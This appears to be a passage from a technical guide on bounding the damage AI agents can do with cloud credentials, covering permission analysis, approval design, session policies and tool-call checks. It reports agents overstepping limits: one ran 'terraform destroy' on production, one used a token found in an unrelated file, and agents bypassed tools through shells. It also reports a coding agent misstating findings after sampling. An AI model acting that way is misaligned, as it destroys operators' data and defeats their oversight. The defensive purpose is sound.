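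Gouglidis and colleagues checked their model with NuSMV, a program that explores every state of a system, and got the expected answers for three examples from Google's documentation. This shows that their method can represent inheritance, but they didn't compare it with Google's real authorization engine, whereas Barnett and colleagues made that comparison for AWS. The Google examples also leave out conditions, and the model has no deny policies. Leaving out deny policies can only overstate a credential's reach, as with AWS's service control policies.

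#### Exclusions and wildcards on Azure

An Azure role lists permitted operations under Actions and exclusions under NotActions. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* describes a program that expands both lists and subtracts the exclusions from the permitted operations. For example, `Microsoft.AAD/*` covers every operation in a directory service, and excluding the read and delete operations leaves five.

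Although NotActions resembles an AWS deny statement, it only removes operations from its own role. An identity can still delete resources if a second role allows it. An analyst who translated NotActions into an AWS deny would wrongly conclude that deletion is impossible and underestimate what an agent could destroy.

Azure's wildcards can also match more than the person writing a role expects. A custom role can have a wildcard in the middle of an operation's name, so the pattern `Microsoft.Aut*s/delete` covers both deleting administrators in the authorization service and deleting certificates in an unrelated automation service. The study searched for the widest patterns that could be built from each of Azure's 15,481 management operations, excluding obvious ones such as `*`. For about half of the operations, it found a pattern that extended into another service.

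That result shows what the syntax permits, not what customers usually write. It also covers only management operations. Azure lists permissions for the data itself separately, under dataActions, so a complete analysis has to expand both. The analysis should also be repeated, because a wildcard can cover new operations when Microsoft adds them.

### Asking a coding agent to investigate

A coding agent can read policies, follow connections between them and explain the results in ordinary language. In September 2026, Goldberg and colleagues tested how well Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) do this. The agents had read-only access to a live company's AWS accounts and used the AWS command line to answer 28 questions, such as which roles could read the storage buckets.

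The third competitor was Sola's own product, which used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to query the prebuilt graph. A separate agent proposed the questions after surveying the accounts, and a security practitioner removed unrealistic ones before the test.

To score the answers, a language model split each one into factual claims and combined the claims from all three systems into a pool. It weighted each claim by its importance for security and checked whether the claim was well founded. A system's coverage is:

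*coverage* = total weight of the system's valid claims / total weight of all claims in the pool

Suppose the three systems together found ten public buckets of equal importance, and one system found six of them. Its coverage would be 0.6. If the company had 20 public buckets, that system would have found only 30% of them, but its coverage would still be 0.6. Coverage therefore compares the systems with one another and doesn't measure how complete any system's findings are.

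| Question | Sola's product | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 questions | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| The four blast-radius questions | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Rank my resources by blast radius | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Which roles can read my S3 buckets? | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Who can decrypt my encryption keys? | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| For my riskiest role, what can it reach? | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
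| Which secrets can more than one identity read? | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Sola's product had the highest coverage on 24 questions. Its lead was largest on questions that required checking every resource in the company. The three systems scored almost the same on what the riskiest role can reach, the question closest to checking one agent's credential. Each covered less than half of what the three found together.

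#### Sampling and generalising

Claude Code, a coding agent, gave a dangerously wrong answer when asked which roles could read an account's S3 buckets. It reported that no bucket policies existed, but it had looked at only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and had checked for policies in only four groups of them. Policies on 65 of the account's buckets granted everyone read access, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Five outside accounts could also read buckets, one of them as many as 53.

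Goldberg and colleagues call this pattern "sample-and-generalise". The agent inspects part of a large collection, then makes a claim about all of it. Claude Code disclosed the size of its sample, but in a separate caveats field below the answer, so a reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

Sampling more carefully would not have solved the problem. If 65 of 5,000 buckets have an open read grant, a random sample of 40 has about a 59% chance of missing them all:

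(1 − 65/5,000)^40 ≈ 0.59

An agent would have to check about 230 random buckets to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It could instead write a short script to request every bucket's policy, which would take a little over eight minutes for 5,000 buckets at ten requests per second. The failure came from how the agent used its limited time and turns, and an operator can reduce the risk by requiring a complete list before the agent draws any conclusion.

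#### How much weight the test can bear

All six researchers work for Sola, which has an interest in the result. They reported the questions their product lost, and they hid which system wrote each answer during grading. But they chose the questions and the scoring method, and no outside group supplied a list of correct answers. They also didn't measure how often agents sample and generalise.

The coding agents had no security-specific tools or instructions, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that these would have made them stronger competitors. An agent that could call Access Analyzer, an escalation scanner and a script for collecting policies might do much better. But the tested agents ran on more capable models than Sola's product did, so a weaker model does not explain their lower scores.

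The claim that Sola's product costs about 18 times less per question than Claude Code is less convincing because it is based only on the text the models produced while answering. It leaves out the cost of building and updating the graph, and the researchers didn't record how much text Sola's model read.

The test gives good reason not to trust an unaided coding agent's claim that something doesn't exist in a large account, but it is weak evidence of how much better a given entitlement product would be.

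### Choosing and checking a tool

Any tool that reads a company's policies needs its own credential. Read-only access is enough to report problems, but a product that also fixes them must be able to change permissions, which may let it grant itself almost anything. The operator should include that credential in the analysis, along with any credential a coding agent uses to investigate. The agent's credential should be read-only and separate from the one under review.

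Before relying on a product, an operator can test it on a role whose reach is already known, such as ReportAgent. A product that reports 40 readable buckets in the role's own account has left out payroll's bucket policy, and one that reports no way to delete tables has missed the route through etl-nightly. The test is quick and would expose serious gaps, though a product that passes could still miss less familiar routes.

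| Situation | Best starting point | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| A few particular requests by one AWS role | The policy simulator | Resource policies, which it ignores for roles |
| Access to a few critical AWS buckets or tables | Access Analyzer's internal findings | Functions, secrets and other roles |
| An AWS role that has been in use for months | Unused-access findings | Actions on stored data, and rare tasks |
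| A new credential with no history | An analysis of its policies and escalation routes | Whether the collection of policies is complete |
| Many accounts or several cloud providers | An entitlement product or prebuilt graph | Its handling of each provider's deny rules, and the age of its data |
| An unusual question about one role | A coding agent with read-only access and analysis tools | How many resources it inspected, and any claim that something doesn't exist |

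## Bounding the damage of one proposed action

If an operator knows what a credential can reach, they can bound the harm of an action before the agent takes it. If the agent uses only credential *c* for the action, the harm can be no worse than the worst that *c*'s reach allows.

Let *H*(*s*) be the harm that a sequence of requests *s* causes, including harm that comes later. For any action *a*:

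*H*(*a*) ≤ max { *H*(*s*) : every request in *s* is in *reach*(*c*) }

The requests that make up *a* are one of the sequences on the right of the formula, so *a* can't do more harm than the worst of those sequences. The formula doesn't include the agent's prompt, skill or motives, so the bound is the same for a careful agent, a mistaken one and one following an attacker's instructions. The hard parts are showing that all the action's requests belong to *reach*(*c*) and judging how much harm the worst sequence would do.

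### How much can happen before the next check

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) measures an agent's blast radius up to the point where it needs a new authorization. The maximum blast radius therefore depends on whether the operator checks each API request, each tool call, or only the task as a whole.

#### One API request

If the operator checks every request, the damage is limited to what the worst single request in the credential's direct reach can do. According to AWS's *DeleteObjects*, one S3 request can name up to 1,000 objects to delete from a single bucket. S3 handles each object separately, so it can delete some and refuse others.

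| Request by ReportAgent | The most it can do |
|---|---|
| Read an object | Disclose one object from any of 39 buckets |
| Write an object | Permanently replace one object in any of 39 buckets, including a backup |
| Delete objects | Permanently delete 1,000 objects in one of 33 buckets |
| Update the code of etl-nightly | Delete 12 DynamoDB tables when the function next runs |

The number of objects doesn't show which request is worst. One backup object may contain a whole database, so replacing it could do more harm than deleting 1,000 temporary files. The code update names only a function, but it may be the worst of the four requests because whatever code the agent puts there will run as EtlRole.

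The limit of 1,000 deletions holds because ReportAgent can't change a bucket's settings. A role with permission for every S3 action could also set lifecycle rules, which make S3 delete objects after a certain time. AWS's *How do I use a lifecycle configuration rule* shows how one configuration can permanently empty a bucket of millions of objects, including their old versions. S3 runs the rules once a day and may take a few days to finish.

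AWS's *PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration* tells administrators who want to prevent object deletion to deny s3:DeleteObject, s3:DeleteObjectVersion and s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration. The SCP on ReportAgent's account forbids deleting objects in the backup buckets but not setting lifecycle rules. Another role in the account with permission to set those rules could still empty the buckets by making their objects expire.

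#### One tool call that runs a script

A script can send thousands of requests after a single approval. Emptying a bucket of 2 million objects takes 2,000 deletion requests, which take 200 seconds at ten requests a second. A script can also assume other roles and use the credentials it receives. Unless something outside the script limits it, the upper bound on its damage is everything the credential can reach. For ReportAgent, that is every object in 39 buckets and the 12 tables.

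A short time limit can still allow a lot of damage. At ten requests a second, a 60-second limit allows 600 requests, enough to delete 600,000 objects. It also allows the single request needed to replace etl-nightly's code.

Requests can also do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. If a company keeps its accounts in one bucket and their only backup in another, it can recover from losing either one but not both. An operator who judged each request separately would underestimate the harm the script could do.

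Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes a tool call of this kind. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". The agent had created duplicate resources, and Grigorev asked it to remove them. It unpacked an archive from Grigorev's old computer, replacing the current state file with one that listed the production systems. Then it ran `terraform destroy`.

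That command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers of a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework. Grigorev saw the agent propose the command and let it run, because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. The command named no resources, so a reviewer had to read the state file to know what Terraform would delete. Only the AWS credential limited what Terraform could delete.

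#### An open-ended task

If the operator approves only the task, the ceiling on damage is set by everything the credential can reach at any point while the agent works. For ReportAgent, this is the same ceiling as for an unlimited script, plus any bucket that someone creates during that time. The agent can also look for another route when a request is refused, which makes it more likely to get close to the ceiling.

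*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a way to lower the maximum damage an agent can do during a long task. Each resource gets a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent gets a budget. Before each action, the system subtracts the action's score from the budget, or blocks the action if its score exceeds what remains. If each bucket scored 0.2 and ReportAgent had a budget of 0.5, it could damage at most two buckets. The paper proves that when one agent delegates to another, the second can never do more damage than the first could.

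The proof takes the scores as given, so a bad score produces a bad limit. If the operator scored etl-nightly as one harmless function, the budget would not protect the 12 tables.

### What must be true for the ceiling to hold

#### The agent uses no other credential

This premise did not hold when the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file. A ceiling computed from the credential the agent was supposed to use would not have covered the Railway volume.

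*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as everything it can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. That is the right definition, but the paper's guarantees exclude undeclared credentials. *CONTINUITY* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that check an agent's tool calls. These systems can't stop an effect the agent causes another way, such as through a shell command, a browser or a direct call to a provider's software library. The paper recommends testing which effects the agent can cause, not only which tools are registered.

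If the agent uses another credential from the same company's AWS accounts, the logs will show an unexpected principal. AWS's logs won't record the use of another provider's credential, so the first sign of it may be missing data.

The operator should add to the ceiling the full reach of every credential the agent's process can read. If the process can read files that nobody has searched for credentials, policy analysis can't provide a ceiling, and the operator needs to run the agent somewhere without those files. The agent can also do harm without any credential, for example by deleting files on its own machine.

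#### The policies are up to date

Findings from Access Analyzer can be a day old, and even policies the operator has just downloaded may not be the ones in force. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that changes take time to reach all of AWS's servers and that IAM also caches older data. Some servers may still allow an action for a while after an administrator removes permission for it.

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives typical times for access changes to take effect. A policy change takes about two minutes, sometimes longer, while a change to a group's membership can take hours. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, so the longer delay is the one that leaves unwanted access in place.

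Such a failure shows up when a request succeeds although the current policies forbid it. Combining the reach computed under the old policies with the reach computed under the new ones widens the ceiling, but it can still miss some access when two policies change together.

Suppose an administrator removes ReportAgent's permission to delete objects, then removes the SCP's protection for backups because it now seems unnecessary. Both the old policies and the new ones prevent ReportAgent from deleting backups. But a server that has received the new SCP and still has the old identity policy would allow it. Until both changes have spread, the operator should assume that an allow statement applies if either version contains it, and that a deny statement applies only if both versions do.

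#### The analysis misses nothing

When the policy simulator tests one action on several resources, its main result is now the most restrictive decision for any of them, according to AWS's *EvaluationResult*. An analysis that uses only this result can miss access. For example, a test of whether ReportAgent can delete objects in the account's 40 buckets would return an explicit deny because the SCP protects six of them. A script that read only that result would report that the role can't delete anything. The results for individual buckets would show that it can, although the simulator is known to be wrong about payroll.

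Conditions with unknown values cause similar trouble. If the list of missing values described in AWS's *ResourceSpecificResult* isn't empty, an implicit deny from the simulator means only that the action is possibly allowed. To get a safe upper bound, the operator can follow Shevrin and Margalit's model and treat unknown conditions as met in allow statements and unmet in deny statements.

The operator can look for such mistakes by sending requests that should fail against a test object that nobody needs. If any request succeeds, the analysis is wrong. Even if they all fail, mistakes may remain in cases the operator didn't test.

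#### Every effect passes through the access check and falls on the named resource

AWS checks whether a principal may perform an action on a resource, but the effects can go much further. The code update to etl-nightly is one example, and there are others:

| Permitted request | What else it can affect | How to widen the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Update or delete a CloudFormation stack that has its own role | Anything that role can change | Add the role's reach |
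| Run a statement through the RDS Data API | Anything the database login can change | Assume the whole database, unless someone has checked the login's permissions |
| Delete an RDS database | Its automated backups | Count those backups as lost |
| Set a bucket's lifecycle rules | Every object in the bucket | Count the whole bucket as lost |

**Actions under another role.** A CloudFormation stack is a group of resources that the service manages together. If the stack has a service role, CloudFormation uses that role for every operation on the stack, whoever requests it. AWS's *Amazon CloudFormation service role* warns that people can use the role through the stack without having the iam:PassRole permission. A scanner that looks only for iam:PassRole would miss this route.

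**Permissions inside a database.** The RDS Data API lets programs send database commands through AWS. AWS's *Authorizing access to the Amazon RDS Data API* explains that AWS checks whether the caller can access the database cluster and a secret containing a database login, then uses that login to connect. The database's own rules determine what the login can do, and those rules don't appear in any AWS policy.

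AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS Data API* classifies ExecuteStatement as a "Write" action whether the statement reads one row or deletes a table, so the label doesn't help bound the damage. An operator will see no error, because the analysis of AWS permissions is correct but doesn't cover the SQL. The warning sign is a permitted action that carries commands in another language, such as SQL, or that reaches an application with its own user accounts and permissions.

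**Backups stored with the data.** According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting an RDS database also deletes its automated backups by default, but not its manual snapshots. AWS takes a final snapshot unless the request disables this, which an agent that writes its own requests can do.

Grigorev expected to find the nightly backups after the deletion, but they had disappeared with the database. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says recovery might be possible for up to six days. That is a reason to call support quickly, but recovery isn't guaranteed, so the operator should count the data as lost when setting a ceiling on the damage.

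A company can discover this problem safely by trying to restore its backups. Grigorev now has a program that creates a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup works, but not that it would survive an agent's mistake. To protect against such mistakes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that no credential available to the agent be able to delete or replace recovery material, or shorten how long the company keeps it.

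#### Permissions stay the same until the action ends

AWS checks permissions again for each request, so a credential's reach can grow during a long task. If a colleague gives ReportAgent every S3 permission at noon, a ceiling computed that morning will leave out lifecycle rules. The operator can detect changes by downloading the policies again and comparing them with the earlier copy.

It's best to repeat the analysis before each tool call that could do serious harm. If that isn't practical, the operator can ignore the identity policy and compute a wider ceiling from limits that change less often. ReportAgent's permissions boundary allows only S3 and Lambda actions, so its ceiling would include every S3 and Lambda action that no other policy denies. The operator would also have to check for resource policies that name the agent's session, because these bypass the boundary.

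### Telling a harmless read from a deletion

The ceiling depends only on the credential, so it is the same whether ReportAgent reads one report or deletes 1,000 files. An operator who relied only on the ceiling would have to allow both actions or refuse both.

The solution is to include what the operator knows about the particular action:

*possible*(*a*) = *reach*(*c*) ∩ *operations*(*tool*) ∩ *parameters*(*a*)

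The second set contains the requests that the tool's code can make, and the third contains those that match the values in the agent's call. If a tool can only read objects, and the agent asks it for one file in sales-data, the intersection contains only requests to read that file. The operator should then add any indirect effects, because the remaining requests can still cause them.

A program can do most of this matching. Since November 2025, AWS (2025) has published a machine-readable list of the operations each service supports and the permissions each operation needs. The operator still has to find out which operations the tool uses.

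Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub. A common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A call to one of those tools can only read from one repository, even though the token's permissions haven't changed.

This works only if the agent can't bypass the tool, as it could through the command shell in Li and colleagues' tests. A separate tool server that doesn't expose its credential prevents such a bypass. For a command shell, the set of possible operations includes almost everything, so the intersection is no smaller than the credential's reach.

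A read can also lead to harm later, because the agent keeps the information after the request ends. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that reading a customer database and sending an email may each be permitted, but doing the first and then the second may leak the data. Parkinson and colleagues would have the system track what the agent has handled. Once a session has involved both untrusted text and sensitive data, the system would block that session from sending data out or making changes.

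#### Estimates based on simulation or the agent's own view

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) distinguishes between actions by simulating each one on a copy of the system. It adds up the expected disruption:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

Here the weight *w*(*s*) measures how much traffic service *s* handles, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the share of the simulated period during which action *a* makes the service noticeably slower or less reliable. If an action disrupts a service of weight 0.5 for 10% of the period and one of weight 0.2 for 50%, its score is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

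This score is useful for comparing actions such as restarting a server, but it isn't an upper limit on the damage. The simulation may leave out a service or a rare failure, and the score measures disruption, not lost data. An operator could use the score to choose between actions whose worst outcomes are acceptable.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security research on agents, describes another approach, which measures risk by the authority an agent *perceives* it has, based on the text it is working with. This could help predict what the agent will try, but it would be unsafe as a limit on damage because an agent can find permissions it didn't know about when the task began.

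### Deciding whether to allow, ask or refuse

*Faramesh* (2026) suggests, as future work, that access rules could take account of an upper limit on an action's side effects. With the ceiling and the intersection, an operator can already do this in four steps:

1. List the exact requests that the action would send. If that isn't possible, as with many scripts, use the ceiling for the whole tool call.
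2. Compute the possible effects, and widen them for every premise that the operator hasn't confirmed.
3. Compare the worst of these effects with the written description of the credential's intended use, and with the inventory's record of what the company can restore.
4. Choose a decision from the table below, using the strictest one that applies.

| What the action could do | Decision |
|---|---|
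| Only things within the intended use, with no permanent loss | Allow |
| Something outside the intended use, or a permanent loss, where the operator can list everything affected | Ask a person |
| A permanent loss where the operator can't list everything affected | Refuse, and let the agent propose something narrower |
| Anything the company has ruled out in advance | Refuse |

Suppose ReportAgent's company has ruled out changes to code that runs under another role. The procedure then gives these results:

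| Proposed action | Worst effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read one file in the reports folder with a read-only tool | The agent sees the file | Allow |
| Read one file in another bucket with the same tool | The agent sees data that its job doesn't require | Ask |
| Delete three named files with a deletion tool | The company loses three files | Ask |
| Update etl-nightly | The company loses 12 tables | Refuse |
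| Run a shell script with ReportAgent's credential | The company loses the contents of 39 buckets and 12 tables | Refuse |

It is better to run a script with a credential limited enough that the most damage the script could do is acceptable than to refuse every script, which would make many agents useless.

#### When the solver returns "unknown"

Errico's specification includes a decision called "defer" for cases with too little information. The system holds the action while it finds out more. Here the operator can:

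1. **Check the exact request.** The solver may have failed on a broad question, such as whether the role can delete any backup. If the agent has proposed deleting one particular object, there is nothing to search for, and AWS's decision rules will usually give a clear answer.
2. **Fill in missing values.** If the answer depends on the agent's address or the time, the operator can supply it, or check every possible case if there are only a few.
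3. **Assume the worst.** If the answer is still unknown, the operator should treat the request as allowed and use the decision table.

The safe assumption is the opposite when the operator is checking that an agent has the permissions its job requires. An "unknown" then means the permission may be missing, so the operator should test it before the agent starts work.

#### Making approval meaningful

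Asking a person for approval is a weak safeguard if the system asks too often. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Some of those requests were surely harmless, but a person who almost always clicks "yes" may miss a harmful one. Each request should therefore list the resources involved, describe the worst outcome, and state whether the company could undo it. Grigorev might have stopped `terraform destroy` if the request had named the production database.

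The approval should also cover only the exact action the person saw. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security flaws that the developers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what the user had approved. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

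AWS rechecks the credential's permissions for every request, but it doesn't check whether a person has withdrawn an approval, so the operator's own system has to do that immediately before the action. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents whose approval to publish to production disappeared without warning while they worked. A service that checked only whether the code was unchanged published all 12 releases, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publishing blocked all 12. The checks added less than a millisecond on average.

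In 11 of those 12 cases, the agents instead published to a staging system that their instructions named as an approved alternative. An operator who refuses an action should offer the agent a permitted way to continue, so that it has less reason to look for its own.

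## Narrowing a credential before the agent acts

ReportAgent's operator has to refuse every shell script, because a script could destroy the contents of 39 buckets and 12 tables. If the credential could only read the reports folder, the operator could let the agent run scripts. A script could then do no worse to the company's cloud data than disclose those reports.

### Five ways to narrow access

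The options differ mainly in whose requests they limit.

| Change | Whose requests it limits | Does it limit EtlRole too? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the role's identity policy | Everyone who uses the role | No | It can break other programs that share the role |
| Add a permissions boundary | Everyone who uses the role | No | Some resource policies bypass it |
| Add a deny statement to an SCP | Every principal in the chosen member accounts | Yes | It can block legitimate programs |
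| Pass a session policy | One temporary session | No | It fails if the agent can get the role's full credential |
| Use separate identities for reading and writing | Whoever holds each identity | No | Someone has to approve each use of the writing identity |

If a role is used for only one job, the best first step is to narrow its identity policy. The limit then holds however the agent obtained the role's credential, and anyone who downloads the account's policies can see it. If other programs share the role, the operator should give the agent its own role.

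A permissions boundary adds little to a policy that is already narrow, but it helps if other people can edit that policy later. If a colleague gives ReportAgent every S3 permission to fix an urgent problem, a read-only boundary still prevents deletions.

An SCP also limits roles that the agent might gain control of, so it can still help if the analysis missed an escalation route. An SCP suits actions that almost nobody in the account should take. For the backup buckets, the company could block everyone except the backup program's role from writing, deleting or setting lifecycle rules. The operator then has to make sure the agent can't assume that role or change the program's code.

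*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an agent normally use a read-only identity and receive a separate one for a particular write. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the settings, logs and health checks. To undo the release, it would ask for permission to restore one version of one service, and that permission would expire after the call.

The monograph also describes how to test this arrangement. The reading identity must fail to write, and the writing identity must succeed at its one operation but fail at similar destructive ones. The operator should repeat the test whenever a role or tool changes. Separating the identities protects data from changes, but a read-only agent can still leak whatever it reads.

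### A session policy for one task

When one role serves several tasks, the operator can narrow each session instead of the role. A small trusted program, often called a broker, calls AWS's AssumeRole operation and passes a session policy with the call. For ReportAgent's reading task, the policy could be:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
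      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-data/reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-data",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "reports/*"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows the agent to read objects in the folder. The second allows it to list their names, with a condition that keeps it from listing the rest of the bucket.

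A session policy can't add anything to the role's permissions, so the session can make only the requests that both allow:

*reach*(session) = *reach*(role) ∩ *requests the session policy allows*

| Effect | The role's full reach | The session's full reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read objects | 39 buckets | 1 folder in 1 bucket |
| Destroy data by deleting or overwriting objects | 39 buckets | None |
| Delete tables through etl-nightly | 12 tables | None |

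The tables are safe because the session can no longer change the function's code.

Some resource policies can bypass a session policy, just as they can bypass a boundary. If the broker gives each session a new random name, nobody can write a resource policy in advance that grants access to that name. The operator still has to search for resource policies that name everyone as the principal but have a condition limiting access to ReportAgent.

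An AWS session policy can have at most 2,048 characters, so a long list of folders may not fit. A session lasts at least 15 minutes, so the credential for a two-minute job stays valid after the job ends. AWS has no operation that cancels a session, so to end one early, an administrator has to add a deny statement to the role and wait for the change to take effect.

### If the agent can still obtain the original credential

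A session policy restricts only the session that the broker created with it. If the agent can also get an unrestricted session of ReportAgent, its process can reach:

*reach*(session) ∪ *reach*(role) = *reach*(role)

That is 39 buckets and 12 tables again, so the session policy has achieved nothing.

An agent can easily end up with access to an unrestricted session. If ReportAgent is the machine's attached role, any program on the machine can get an unrestricted session from the metadata address. If the broker runs on the same machine and keeps its key in a file the agent can read, the agent can call AssumeRole itself and leave out the session policy. An unrestricted session that an earlier job saved to disk also works until it expires, which can take up to 12 hours.

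The broker should therefore run on a separate machine and pass only the restricted credential to the agent. The agent's machine should either have no attached role or have a firewall that blocks the agent from the metadata address.

GetCallerIdentity can't confirm that a credential has been narrowed, because its response looks the same with and without a session policy. The operator should instead use every credential the agent can find to request something that should fail, such as reading a test file elsewhere in sales-data.

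### Checking a policy before deploying it

IAM Access Analyzer has three *custom policy checks*, which use Zelkova to examine a draft policy. A developer submits the policy's text, and the service returns a pass or a fail.

| Check | It fails if |
|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | The policy allows any request that a reference policy doesn't |
| CheckAccessNotGranted | The policy allows any of the listed actions, or access to any of the listed resources |
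| CheckNoPublicAccess | A resource's policy would make the resource public |

The usual way to use CheckNoNewAccess is to compare a new version of a policy with the old one. A pass means little if the old version was too broad, since ReportAgent's new policy could drop one bucket out of 40 and still pass. The same check can answer better questions if the operator chooses the two policies differently:

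| Reference policy | Policy to test | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| The old identity policy | The draft | The draft adds no access |
| The most the job should ever be able to do | The draft | The draft stays within that limit |
| The draft | The requests the job needs | The draft covers everything the job needs |

The operator could give CheckAccessNotGranted the actions s3:PutObject, s3:DeleteObject, s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration and lambda:UpdateFunctionCode without naming any resources. A pass then means the policy allows none of these actions on any resource. CheckNoPublicAccess is for resource policies, so the operator could use it before changing the bucket policy on sales-data.

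A company can enforce the checks by keeping its policies in a code repository and running the checks on every proposed change. AWS provides tools that extract the policies from CloudFormation templates and Terraform plans. The deployment should stop if a check fails or returns an error. If a coding agent writes the company's infrastructure code, the agent must not be able to edit the reference policies or deploy a policy that hasn't gone through the checks.

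These checks don't combine all the policies that apply to a role, so the operator still needs the combined analysis.

### Cedar and agents' tool calls

AWS also checks agents' tool calls, using Cedar, the policy language whose translation into formulas Torlak proved correct. The feature is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, and AWS released it for general use on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

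The agent sends its tool calls through a gateway, which checks each one against the customer's policies before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks everything by default. A *permit* policy can allow a call, but a matching *forbid* policy always overrides it. If ReportAgent used a tool called ReadFile, its policy could be:

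```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReadFile",
  resource
)
when { context.input.path like "reports/*" };
```

Unlike an AWS identity policy, a Cedar policy can test any of a tool's inputs, such as the amount of a refund. Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies easier for a solver to analyze.

AWS gives an example of a policy change that looks stricter than it is. The policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy denied, now gets the discount. The solver reports that the new policy is more permissive.

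Rewriting a policy can also remove access that users should keep. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing service into three, and the solver finds that owners can no longer see their own private photos.

Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar policy. The service checks that the policy refers to real tools and inputs, then uses the solver to find errors such as conditions that can never be true. It can't detect that a policy allows $1,000 when the administrator meant $100, so a person still has to read the policy.

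#### Rules that depend on earlier calls

AWS also supports rules about sequences of calls, such as reading customer data and then sending an email. Administrators write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that builds on Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples of rules that require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget.

A rule that limits the total amount an agent can transfer can fail when requests arrive at the same time. InfoQ (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, so it allows all three. Counting requests instead prevents this.

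AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode that records a policy's decisions without enforcing them. Operators can use this mode to check whether a new rule would break the agent's work, but the rule protects nothing until they switch to enforcement.

#### New services from December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which turns a company's written rules for agents into rules that a program enforces. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that the service uses mathematical proofs to verify that agents stay within these rules. AWS has used automated reasoning in a service for customers, IAM Access Analyzer, since 2019, although Wheatley writes that it first did so that week.

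AWS also announced IAM for agents, which gives each agent its own identity and credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that AWS has not yet explained how these identities relate to existing roles. If an agent's new identity still gives it access to a broad role, the agent can reach everything that role can.

### What a check on tool calls doesn't restrict

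The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with a command shell and a readable AWS key can bypass every Cedar policy. The gateway also hides tools that the agent could never use. This doesn't reduce what a credential permits, though AWS presents it as an extra layer of protection.

A Cedar policy also doesn't change the permissions of the tool itself. If ReadFile runs under ReportAgent's unrestricted role, a flaw in the tool could expose 39 buckets. For example, its code might treat ".." in a path as "go up one folder". The path `reports/../contracts/2026.pdf` begins with "reports/", so the Cedar policy would allow it, and the tool would then read a file in the contracts folder. The session policy would block that request, because AWS checks the object name that the tool requests after resolving the path.

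Like AWS's own permissions, a Cedar policy doesn't determine what an SQL statement will do inside a database. It also can't account for what a tool's code does after the call, such as starting another program.

An operator should therefore use both a tool policy and narrow credential permissions. The policy can restrict details that AWS's permissions don't cover, such as the size of a refund. The credential's permissions still apply if the agent or the tool gets around the policy.

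### Choosing permissions for each task

Writing a session policy by hand for every task would take too long in a company with many agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could choose the permissions from a description of the task.

The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a list of the permissions it needed from a set of 15. Noyan gave each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, for a total of 31 across the set. The model learned from 500 tasks and was tested on tasks from the other 100.

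Compared with granting all 15 permissions, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model's choices removed 84.4%. About 4.85 points remained per task, of which about 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need.

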